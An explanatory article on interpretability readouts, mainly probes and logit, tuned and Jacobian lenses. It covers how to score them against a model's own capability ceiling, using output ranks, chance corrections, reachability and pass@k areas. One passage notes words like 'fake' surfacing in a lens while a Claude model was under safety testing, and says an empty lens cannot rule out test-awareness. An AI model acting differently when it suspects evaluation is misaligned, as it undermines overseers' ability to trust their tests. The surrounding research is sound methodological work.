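# Telling probe failure from model incapability by scoring readouts against the model's own capability ceiling

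## What do probes and lenses report, and why is a failed readout ambiguous?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Anyone who has a language model's weights can record every number it computes, but the numbers are unlabeled. Researchers have therefore built methods, called readouts, that turn the numbers into statements a person can check, such as "this sentence is in the past tense" or "the animal in question is a spider". The word, fact or property that a readout should recover is its target. The two main kinds of readout are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal numbers, and lenses, which use the model's own output machinery to turn the numbers into a ranked list of words.

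Readouts often fail. The method may have missed something in the model, or there may have been nothing to find, and a raw success rate doesn't distinguish these cases. One remedy is to measure separately how well the model produces the target when asked in a specified way, and to judge the readout against that level, called the model's capability ceiling. The term is loose, because a readout can sometimes exceed the ceiling. The practice has no founding paper or agreed protocol, and researchers apply parts of it in studies of other things.

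### From text to a ranked vocabulary

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. A common word such as "house" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to what is already there instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step, with normalisation left out, roughly as

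$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. It has one vector per position per layer, so a 20-token prompt in a 60-layer model gives 1,200 vectors. A readout takes one or more of these vectors as input.

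After the last layer, a normalisation step and a matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding or output layer, convert the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Tokens are ranked by score, with rank 1 for the highest, and the target's rank is called its output rank. A lens produces the same kind of ranking from an earlier layer, and the target's rank there is called its readout rank.

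*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares readout ranks with a chance level of about half the vocabulary, so in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens an uninformative lens would rank the target around 50,000. Ranks also favour common tokens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, found a correlation of 0.656 between a token's log frequency and a fixed amount that GPT-2's output step adds to the token's score whatever the prompt. A lens can therefore rank commas and spaces near the top even if it has decoded nothing from the model's activations.

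### Probes

A linear probe is the simplest readout:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

The researcher gathers sentences, labels each one (for example, as past tense or not), runs them through the frozen model and records $h_\ell$ at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits $W$ and $b$ so that the formula predicts the labels, with $g$ a softmax if the target is a category, and tests the fitted formula on held-out sentences.

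High accuracy means that the information can be decoded from that layer. It doesn't show that later layers use the information, and a powerful probe may have learned the task from its training examples instead of reading the model. Researchers have devised control tasks to address this second problem. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) points out that the score depends on the probe, the probe's data, the model and the model's training data. Barez and colleagues argue that low accuracy means either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak, so it can't support the conclusion "not encoded". Belinkov quotes earlier papers that did take low accuracy as a sign that the property was missing from the representation.

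### Three lenses

A probe covers only the question for which somebody labelled data. Lenses need no labels, and their possible answers are the whole vocabulary.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output layer to an intermediate vector as though it were the final one:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens is meant to show which next token the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. This works if intermediate layers encode information in the same coordinates as the last layer, an assumption that is less accurate in earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists the lens's known defects: a bias towards certain tokens, unreliable token lists in early layers, and complete failure on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

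Belrose, Furman, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a trained correction for each layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, they found this tuned lens more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens. But because it is trained to predict the model's final output from earlier layers, it can miss intermediates, which the model needs to reach an answer but doesn't write. For example, if the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the answer is "eight" and "spider" is an intermediate. The training objective rewards "eight" at any layer from which "eight" is predictable, but doesn't reward "spider".

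The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. They confirmed that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output in this way, and they replaced the trained correction with a measured one:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

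A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector, at position $t'$, for a tiny change in one number of the present vector, at position $t$. The J-lens averages these tables over a thousand prompts, over source positions $t$, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ to the end of the text. It is built to show which words a vector would, across many contexts, push the model towards saying now or later. Averaging removes the particular use that one prompt makes of a concept. With $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix (no correction), the formula becomes the logit lens, and at the last layer both lenses coincide with the model's own output. For that reason, *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, leaves the last layer out of its measurements.

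*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top. The comparison uses only one prompt, and the author knew beforehand which word to look for.

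The J-lens has limits that affect any count of misses. It reports only single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears at best as the fragment "phot". *Silent Dissent* therefore tracks the first token of each content word in a name and keeps the best rank among them. Depth also matters. Gurnee and colleagues found the lens's token lists noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers the lists become predictions of the next token.

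### One miss, two explanations

An invented example shows the difficulty. A researcher asks a model who wrote the novel *The Lantern Dredger*, and the correct answer is Ottoline Marsk. The surname splits into two tokens, "Mar" and "sk". The researcher applies the J-lens to the last token of the prompt at every layer except the final one. "Mar" never ranks higher than 8,400th in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which is a miss by any reasonable threshold.

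Suppose the model then answers "Marsk". The name was obtainable from its internal state, so the lens should have shown some trace of it, unless the model assembled it only in the last step. Now suppose instead that the model answers "Thomas Hardy", with "Mar" at output rank 22,000, and that "Hardy" topped the lens's list for the last twenty layers. Here the lens worked, because it showed the wrong answer the model was about to give. A scorer who checks only for "Marsk" records the same failure in both cases.

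Crossing the model's ability with the readout's result gives four cases. The grid is plain reasoning and comes from no particular study.

| | Readout recovers the target | Readout misses the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can produce the target** | The readout works on this item. Whether the model uses the information at that point is a separate question. | The miss counts against the readout, at the layers and positions that the researcher examined. |
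| **Model cannot produce the target** | Either the internal state holds more than the model says, or the readout got the answer elsewhere: from the prompt, from its own training, or by luck. | Almost nothing follows about the readout. There may have been nothing to recover. |

In the lower row, "cannot" always means that the model did not give the name when asked in this particular way. It might have given the name under another wording, so an item's row depends on how the researcher measures the model's ability.

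Even when a probe or lens reads out something the model can produce, an intervention is needed to establish whether the model uses it. On a spider question like the one above, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal state with "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The J-lens can miss a property that the model is able to name. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage whose next word should be an adjective. It correctly supplied "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When asked for the part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the lens at three positions of the same passage. So the model could name the property and was using it in both cases, but the name appeared in the lens only when the question called for it. This is a failure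 of the J-lens for anyone who wants to know whether a model tracks grammar, although the lens was designed to detect only concepts in a form ready for words.

Sometimes a readout fails because of how the researcher set up the lens. Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its 48 layers four times. A J-lens aimed at the model's final state returned punctuation throughout the first three passes, which looked as if they had no content. But lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed meaningful content from the second pass onwards.

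### Where the ambiguity does damage

If a test set is full of questions that the model cannot answer, any two lenses will fail on most items, and the gap between their scores will shrink because of the model's limits, not the lenses'. An online course page, *The Jacobian lens*, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on a model of only 0.8 billion parameters, and both scored close to zero on a poetry test (0.039 against 0.031). The page attributes this to the task being too hard for so small a model. That may well be right, but the lens scores alone can't confirm it.

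The GPT-2 replication avoids this problem because its main target was the token the model ranked first, which the model could produce on every item by construction. The J-lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and beat it at one of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those losses count against the lens, or at least against this version of it, which the author fitted on 30 texts and later 150, where Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand. The choice of target also favors the logit lens, which is built to find the next token. However, the J-lens still lost when the author tried tokens further ahead.

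Comparing raw scores between models of different sizes may be even more misleading. Imagine a small model that can produce 20 of 100 targets and a large one that can produce 80, and a lens that recovers three quarters of the producible targets in each and none of the others. The lens works equally well on both models, but its raw scores are 15 and 60. The same problem arises with real data. Gurnee and colleagues told models to hold a concept in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, and the concept tended to appear in the lens more often as models grew. Larger models may be better at the mental task or easier to read, and the rate alone is consistent with both explanations. In a related task, silently counting the characters in a line, the share of correct numbers in the lens for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the researchers phrased the instruction, although the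 lens stayed the same. They suspect that the task is hard to perform and hard to specify, which would mean the variation comes from the model rather than the lens.

In another experiment, they tested whether removing a concept from a model's internal state stops the model from naming the concept or from avoiding it on request. They first selected the 63 items on which the model did both correctly without the removal, so a failure afterward is evidence of the removal's effect rather than of the model's inability to do the task.

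Misreading a failed readout matters most when someone offers the missing signal as evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens while a Claude model was undergoing a safety test. The absence of such words doesn't show that the model has no suspicion of being tested, because, as in the adjective case, a model can represent a property and act on it without the property's name appearing in the lens. Barez and colleagues count verifying the absence of a capability among the jobs that most need a look inside the model, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. An empty lens can't verify absence until someone has shown that the same lens, on the same model, detects the target when it is known to be there.

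## How is the model's own ability to produce the target measured?

Before blaming a probe or a lens for a miss, a researcher needs to know whether the model could have produced the target. The evidence that takes the least extra computation is the scores the model already computes to pick its next token. Researchers also sample whole replies, add up token probabilities or give the model a choice of answers. Estimates of the same model's ability on the same facts can differ by 20 or 30 points depending on the method.

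### Output rank, step by step

The researcher starts with a prompt that ends where the answer should begin, such as a question followed by "Answer:". The next step is to find the token that stands for the target, which is easy to get wrong because most tokenizers have separate entries for a word with and without a space in front of it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied cases where a model gives a wrong answer although its middle layers contain traces of the right one. They tokenize the prompt, a space and the first accepted answer as one string, and take the first token after the prompt's own, since that is the token the tokenizer really produces in that position. The researcher then runs the model once, reads the final scores at the last position, counts the tokens that score higher than the target, and adds one:

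$$\text{output rank}(a) = 1 + \left|\{v \in V : z_v > z_a\}\right|$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $z_v$ is the model's final score for token $v$, and $a$ is the target token. Only strictly higher scores count, so a target that ties for first place gets rank 1. Ruscio and Thompson omit the added 1, so their best rank is 0.

In an invented example, the prompt ends "What is the capital of Australia? Answer:" and the target is " Canberra", with its leading space. The four highest scores are 17.9 for a line break, 17.2 for " Sydney", 16.8 for " The" and 16.1 for " Canberra". Three tokens score higher than the target, so its output rank is 4. A researcher who looked up "Canberra" without the space might find it at rank 900 and conclude that the model could not produce the answer.

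Even the correct rank needs interpretation. The line break is formatting, and " The" could be the start of "The capital is Canberra". Ruscio and Thompson handle the line break by ranking the target only among content tokens, those containing a letter or a digit, which moves " Canberra" up to rank 3. They also compute a margin, the target's score minus the score of the strongest other content token. Here that token is " Sydney", and the margin is 16.1 − 17.2 = −1.1, which makes " Sydney" about three times as probable as " Canberra". The margin measures how far the target trails, which the rank does not, since a target that trails by a factor of a thousand could also have rank 4.

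"Output token rank" is not a standard term. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the position of the token that the model itself selected, whether or not that token is correct. This rank is useful for predicting errors, but it gives no information about a target the model didn't choose.

### What the other measures overstate and understate

| Measure | What the researcher records | Overstates ability when | Understates ability when |
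|---|---|---|---|
| Output rank | The target token's position among all next tokens | The first token is right and the rest of the answer is wrong | The reply opens with some other token, or uses another accepted name |
| Top-k inclusion | Whether the output rank is k or better | The list holds many plausible answers of the same type | As for output rank, but less often |
| Accuracy over sampled answers | The share of complete replies that are correct | The answer is easy to guess, or the grader is lenient | The one wording used happens to suit the model badly |
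| Probability of the full answer | The combined probability of all the answer's tokens | The later tokens follow almost automatically from the first | The answer is long, or has several accepted forms |
| Multiple choice | The share of items on which the model picks the right option | The model guesses, eliminates options or favours a position | The model copes badly with the format |

Top-k inclusion is useful because the model can still get credit when " The" or a line break is more likely than the answer. But if the answer is a colour, the ten most likely tokens may include most of the common colours, in which case a top-10 criterion would credit the model with nearly every such answer. Top-k inclusion is usually labelled pass@k, but in tests of sampled answers, pass@k means the chance that at least one of k complete attempts succeeds, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

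Sampling tests complete replies, so it works even when answers are long or begin in unusual ways. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and grades every reply against the correct answer. Agreement among the replies can't replace grading, because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem from Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. On GPQA-Diamond, a four-option test, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it.

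The probability of the full answer requires no sampling. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and a question $Q$, its logarithm is

$$\log P(y \mid Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, Q)$$

The researcher feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and records the probability the model gave each next token. Suppose a surname has two tokens with probabilities 0.02 and 0.95. Their product is 0.019, and the 0.95 is weak evidence that the model knows the name, because the model had already received the first token. When several answers are acceptable, scoring only one can understate the model's ability. If a model gives 0.30 to "Britain", 0.25 to "the UK" and 0.20 to "United Kingdom", no single form scores above 0.30, although the model gives a correct answer with probability 0.75.

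A model's probabilities can also reveal ability that prompting misses. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares two tests of grammatical knowledge, one that reads the model's probabilities and one that asks in a prompt. The paper tested Google's open Gemma 3 models, and in the languages with the most resources, accuracy was higher with probabilities than with prompts by 0.473 at 1 billion parameters but only 0.070 at 27 billion. A ceiling based on prompts alone would have made the small model look far less able than its probabilities suggest and exaggerated the difference between the two sizes.

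### Multiple choice and guessing

Multiple choice needs a correction, because a model that knows nothing still gets some items right. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the items and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is then $a = K + (1 - K)c$, and solving for $K$ gives

$$K = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

With four options, $c = 0.25$, and an accuracy of 0.62 gives $K = 0.37 / 0.75$, or about 0.49. Of 100 items, the model would be able to answer about 49, choose at random on the other 51 and get about 13 of those right, for a total of 62.

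The formula assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two, and the formula counts the extra correct answers as knowledge. Models may also favour a position in the list. Althoubi cites an experiment in which shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29. On a four-option test, that would lower $K$ from 0.33 to 0.05. Rotating the correct answer through every position and averaging the results removes most of this effect.

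The answer format can also hide a model's ability, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports two cases. A commonsense deficit of 3.0 points initially appeared in all 12 of its fine-tuned models. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and allowed only an option letter as the reply, the deficit became an advantage of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. On logic questions, the letter-only prompt lowered the base model's accuracy to 29.6%, below the 33% expected by chance. Corrected for chance, that score is about −0.06. A model can't know a negative share of the answers, so the low score probably reflects the format rather than the model's ability.

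Open-ended questions are sensitive in the same way. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) tests whether models reason better about kinship when the puzzle uses ordinary family words instead of made-up ones. A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters did 35.6 points better with the ordinary words. Listing the 15 permitted answers in the prompt cut that advantage to 4.0 points, and it turned a Qwen model's 11.6-point advantage into a 9.8-point deficit. Neither version gives the model's "real" score, because listing the answers also changes the task. The model no longer has to come up with the word itself.

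### An intermediate needs its own question

Output rank works as a measure of the model's ability when the target is the answer, but not when it is an intermediate step. Wang and Reid use the riddle "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", where the intermediate is Italy. A model that has worked out the country should give its highest scores to words for money, so " Italy" may well come out at rank 500. That rank doesn't indicate inability, because "Italy" would be a wrong answer.

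Wang and Reid found a related pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, a conventional model they used as a baseline. On a prompt about sport, related words that the model never wrote appeared in the J-lens at 123 combinations of layer and position in the middle of the network, but at none in the last eight layers. Words that the model did write still appeared at 116 combinations in those last layers. If unspoken concepts tend to disappear before the last layers, a ceiling measured at the output will be too low for them, and they are the targets that make lenses interesting.

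The researcher can test each step of the riddle separately by prompting the model with "The country shaped like a boot is" and "The currency used in Italy is", then measuring the output rank of each answer. The first rank is the ceiling for reading out Italy. The second helps explain a wrong final answer, but a model that knows the country and not the currency still has an intermediate for the lens to find. It helps to reuse the riddle's wording, since an easier phrasing such as "Which European country looks like a boot on the map?" might get an answer that the original would not.

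This ceiling may be too high, because the model can use all its layers to find the country when the researcher asks for it alone. In the full riddle, it has to find the country early enough to leave some layers for the currency. In Ouro, which runs its layers four times, Wang and Reid's lens showed only words like "boots" and "footwear" during the first pass, and "Italy" appeared in the second. A model that runs its layers only once might answer the separate question correctly but not find the country in time to use it in the riddle.

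A model that answers the separate question correctly may still skip that step in the longer one. Wang and Reid asked Ouro and Huginn which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro answered "the Italian lira". Huginn, which repeats a block of four layers 16 times, answered that it was the euro, and words connected with Italy hardly appeared in its lens. Wang and Reid attribute this answer to the association of "2002" and "currency" with "euro". Even if Huginn could name Italy when asked only for the country, the near absence of Italy from the lens might be accurate, because the model may have answered without identifying the country.

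### The same facts, asked ten ways

WikiProfile, a benchmark from Google Research, is the largest demonstration that a model's capability ceiling depends on the question asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and wrote ten questions about each.

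Two of the ten questions test encoding, or whether the model has stored the fact at all. In one, the model reads about 100 words of the source passage, stopping just before the answer, and has to continue the text. The other gives the same passage but ends with a direct question. Four more questions test knowledge without the passage. Two ask for the fact in the direct order (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?), each in two phrasings. When a model can answer these questions about a fact it has encoded, the researchers call this recall. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions that test recognition. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary of the work for a general audience, describes recognition as identifying the correct fact among alternatives.

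The researchers sampled eight replies to every question from each of 13 models. A question's grade is the share of replies that were correct, excluding the few that the grader couldn't classify as correct or incorrect. A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and as knowing the fact only if it passes all four knowledge questions. For recognition questions, the researchers shuffled the options so that the correct answer appeared in each position exactly twice across the eight replies.

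By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without a reasoning phase. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11–12%. One could defend either about 70% or about 97% as the single ceiling for a lens on these facts.

Part of this difference comes from the pass rules. If a model passed each question with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two questions on 99% of the facts but all four of four on only 66%, even with no real difference between storing and recalling. Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the gap still overstates how much knowledge the model holds and can't reach.

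This objection is weaker against the result on reverse questions, because the same rule applies to both directions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. When the models could choose from options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers conclude that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing it in reverse. A model can therefore recognize "Oasis" as the answer but fail to say it, so the ceiling for a lens test on such an item depends on whether the model has to write the target or only choose it.

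### Does the wording matter?

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with that result. It reworded the questions of six benchmarks, usually in seven to ten equivalent ways, and tested more than twenty models on them. It defines a question's accessibility as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. The median model answered 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others. The figure was 37% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and only 6% on SimpleQA, where most questions were too hard for the models in any wording.

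The two findings are compatible because Calderon and colleagues compared the distributions of scores over the whole set, and two phrasings can succeed on the same number of facts without succeeding on the same facts. One wording is therefore enough for a researcher who only needs the average ceiling, but using it to sort individual items into "can produce" and "cannot produce" will put some in the wrong group. Faghih and colleagues found that the benchmark's own wording gave the opposite of the model's usual result on a median of 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions.

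Random variation between samples doesn't explain these differences. In 11 of 12 comparisons, two wordings disagreed about correctness more often than two samples of the same wording did. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. So drawing more samples from one prompt is a poor way to look for ability. When Faghih and colleagues made five attempts with five wordings instead of one wording, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose by up to 9.7 percentage points, and the share with all five correct fell by up to 11.3 points. If the original wording is among those tested, accuracy on it always falls between the share of questions the model gets right in every wording and the share it gets right in at least one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) treats the upper figure as the model's knowledge ceiling and also finds it well above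 the accuracy on the original wording.

### Realised and reachable answers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, give this distinction a precise form. A question is realised if the model's default procedure answers it correctly. It is reachable if a stated search finds a correct answer within a fixed number of attempts. Write $s_{ij} = 1$ if the $j$-th of $K$ attempts at question $i$ is correct, and $s_{ij} = 0$ if it isn't. Then

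$$\text{reachable}_i = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{K} (1 - s_{ij})$$

The product is 0 if any attempt succeeds, and the question then counts as reachable. Here $K$ is the number of attempts and is unrelated to the guessing correction. The share of realised questions is the model's realised performance, and they call the share of reachable questions the reachable ceiling. They stress that failing to find an answer with this search doesn't show that the model can't produce it.

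The gap between the two numbers can be large or small. On 150 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a realised accuracy of 13.3%, but at least one of its eight attempts was correct on 44.7% of the problems. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 32.7% and 35.3%. Voting among the eight attempts raised the Llama model's accuracy to just 18.7%, so most of the additional correct answers were useful only to someone who already knew which ones were correct.

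Searching over many attempts also makes lucky successes more likely. Eight random guesses on a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time, and a model can reach a correct numerical answer through faulty reasoning. The reachable ceiling should therefore be compared with its own chance level, which rises with the number of attempts.

Training can move a model's realised performance and its ceiling over many attempts in opposite directions. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B on 300 mathematics problems before and after DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Realised performance rose from 55.0% to 69.7%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 200 attempts fell from 96.0% to 82.7%. On a set of 150 problems, doubling the attempts to 400 didn't raise the trained model's ceiling. A researcher comparing a lens before and after training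 would find that the ceiling rose by one measure and fell by the other.

Sometimes one identifiable part of the network keeps a model from writing the correct answer. Li and colleagues collected questions on which a model ranked the correct option first but wrote a wrong answer. In six models of 0.5 to 31 billion parameters, switching off one MLP block repaired 68–92% of these failures and caused errors on at most 12% of a separate set of questions that the model had answered correctly. It would therefore have been misleading to describe the models as unable to produce the answers to the failed questions.

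The right ceiling depends on the claim. A lens applied to the last token of a prompt reads the model's state before the model has written anything. The fairest comparison is the model's immediate answer to the same prompt, with no reasoning phase, because each token the model writes changes that state. A lens isn't defective for missing an answer that the model produces only once in 200 attempts. But a claim that the model lacks a fact or ability altogether needs the widest practical search over wordings, formats and samples.

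### Errors that make the ceiling too low

The most common error is to read the score at the wrong token position. Many models open their replies with a line break, a bold marker or a phrase such as "The answer is". The answer then begins several tokens later, and its rank at the first position means little. Ruscio and Thompson saw this in base models, which have no training as chat assistants, when the prompt contained no worked examples. They added three examples to every prompt. They also compute, among replies whose full text is correct, the share whose first token belongs to an accepted answer, and they reject the set-up if that share is 70% or less. Their eight main models scored between 96.3% and 100%.

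The check uses only correct replies because the answer's starting point is known only in those. This is a limitation, since a model might open its reply differently when it is unsure. The number of replies can also be small. Llama-3.2-1B answered 14.2% of the 500 questions correctly, so its check uses 71 replies.

Scoring only one of several accepted names also lowers measured ability, but by less. Ruscio and Thompson's target is the first token of the first name on the list of accepted answers, so a model that outputs "Holland" where the list begins with "Netherlands" counts as failing. When they accepted the first token of any listed name, the share of items with the right first token rose by 2.8 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 28.4% to 33.2%. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) face the same problem with football clubs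 and take the highest score among several possible first tokens of each club's name.

When an answer has several tokens, requiring a high probability for the whole string makes the ceiling too low, for the reasons given above, while checking only the first token makes it too high, because "San" begins both San Francisco and San Diego. Ruscio and Thompson found that Llama-3.1-8B chose the right first token on 142 questions but gave a wrong full answer on 18 of them. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, the full answer was wrong on 18 of 75 such questions. Reporting both the first-token rank and the accuracy of the full reply is easy and reveals this gap.

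Graders also lower the ceiling if they mark unparseable replies as wrong. Althoubi reports the share of readable replies next to every accuracy figure, so readers can distinguish wrong choices from replies the grader couldn't match to any option.

Common software returns the model's last vector already normalised, but the code for the first version of Ruscio and Thompson's paper normalised it again before computing the scores. They found the mistake by rebuilding the scores from the recorded vector on 50 questions per model and comparing the top token with the model's actual first choice. The two agreed on 96–100% of the questions with one normalisation, but on 16–88% with two, depending on the model. Every output rank in the first version therefore came from distorted scores, and Ruscio and Thompson withdrew one of their conclusions, a division of models into two types.

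The bug was easy to overlook because the distorted scores still looked reasonable. For Qwen2.5-3B, where the top token was right only 16% of the time, the distorted scores had an average correlation of 0.956 with the real ones.

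## How is a readout scored against the model's own ability?

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the J-lens in July 2026 and compared it with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts, which other researchers have since reused. Each prompt has a known intermediate that doesn't appear in its text. On a multihop prompt, for example, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The other five sets are association, multilingual, order of operations, poetry and typo.

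Every target is a single token, and the researchers applied the lenses at one chosen position in each prompt. They counted an intermediate as recovered at k if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of intermediates recovered. For a single score, they took the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1.

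The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both, and on association and poetry it recovered almost nothing. The J-lens already beat the other two when the researchers averaged over 10 texts instead of 1,000.

Their description of the evaluation includes no step that removes prompts on which the model fails. They write that they know which concept the model "should be computing", which is an assumption, not a measurement. The README for *jacobian-lens*, their released code, describes the prompts as synthetic and written by Anthropic. It mentions no filter either, but it refers to a separate file for the contents of each set, and that file could document one. If it doesn't, the published scores are raw recovery rates, and any intermediate that the model never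 computes lowers the lens's score.

For a large Claude model this may matter little, since it can probably solve nearly all the prompts. It matters more when researchers run the same prompts on small models. The course page *The Jacobian lens* did so with Qwen3.5-0.8B, using the best rank over 23 layers:

| Prompt set | J-lens area | Logit-lens area |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
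| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens does best on every set, but its score is 20 times higher on typo than on poetry. The page gives no score for the model's ability that could help explain the difference.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ran the six sets on Qwen3-8B with another measure. They count the combinations of layer and position at which the lens's top ten tokens include the intermediate. The standard J-lens averaged 18.7 such combinations, and a version built only from the 20% of position pairs with the strongest influence averaged 22.1. The count works for comparing versions of one lens on one model, which is their purpose. It doesn't work for comparing models, because it rises with the number of layers, and an average of 10 could come from one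 intermediate that appears at 100 combinations and nine that never appear. They don't report whether Qwen3-8B can solve the prompts either.

### The area under pass@k

The area is easiest to understand for a single item. Suppose the lens's best rank for the target is $r$. Then pass@k is 0 for every k below $r$ and 1 from $r$ onwards. On a logarithmic axis from $k = 1$ to some largest value $K$, the curve stays at 1 from $\ln r$ to $\ln K$, so the area is $\ln K - \ln r$. Dividing by the full width of the axis, $\ln K$, gives

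$$A(r) = 1 - \frac{\ln r}{\ln K} \quad \text{for } r \le K, \qquad A(r) = 0 \quad \text{for } r > K$$

The pass@k curve for a whole set is the average of the curves for its items, so the area for the set is the average of $A(r)$. (A program that computes pass@k at only a few values of k and joins the points will get a slightly different number.)

With $K = 1000$, rank 1 scores 1, and each tenfold increase in rank number lowers the score by a third of a point, so rank 10 scores 0.67, rank 100 scores 0.33 and rank 1,000 scores 0. An average area of 0.5 corresponds to a rank of about 32 if all the ranks are similar, but a lens that ranks half the targets first and half beyond 1,000 also scores 0.5.

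Which lens scores higher can depend on the choice of $K$. Suppose lens X ranks two targets 1st and 5,000th, and lens Y ranks both 12th. With $K = 100$, X scores 0.50 and Y scores 0.46. With $K = 10{,}000$, X scores 0.54 and Y scores 0.73. Gurnee and colleagues write only that they used "a range of values" of k, so comparing their areas with anyone else's would be risky.

Ranks also have to start at 1, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of models trained to describe another model's activations, gives the top token rank 0, as Ruscio and Thompson do. Ranks from both sources need 1 added before they go into the formula.

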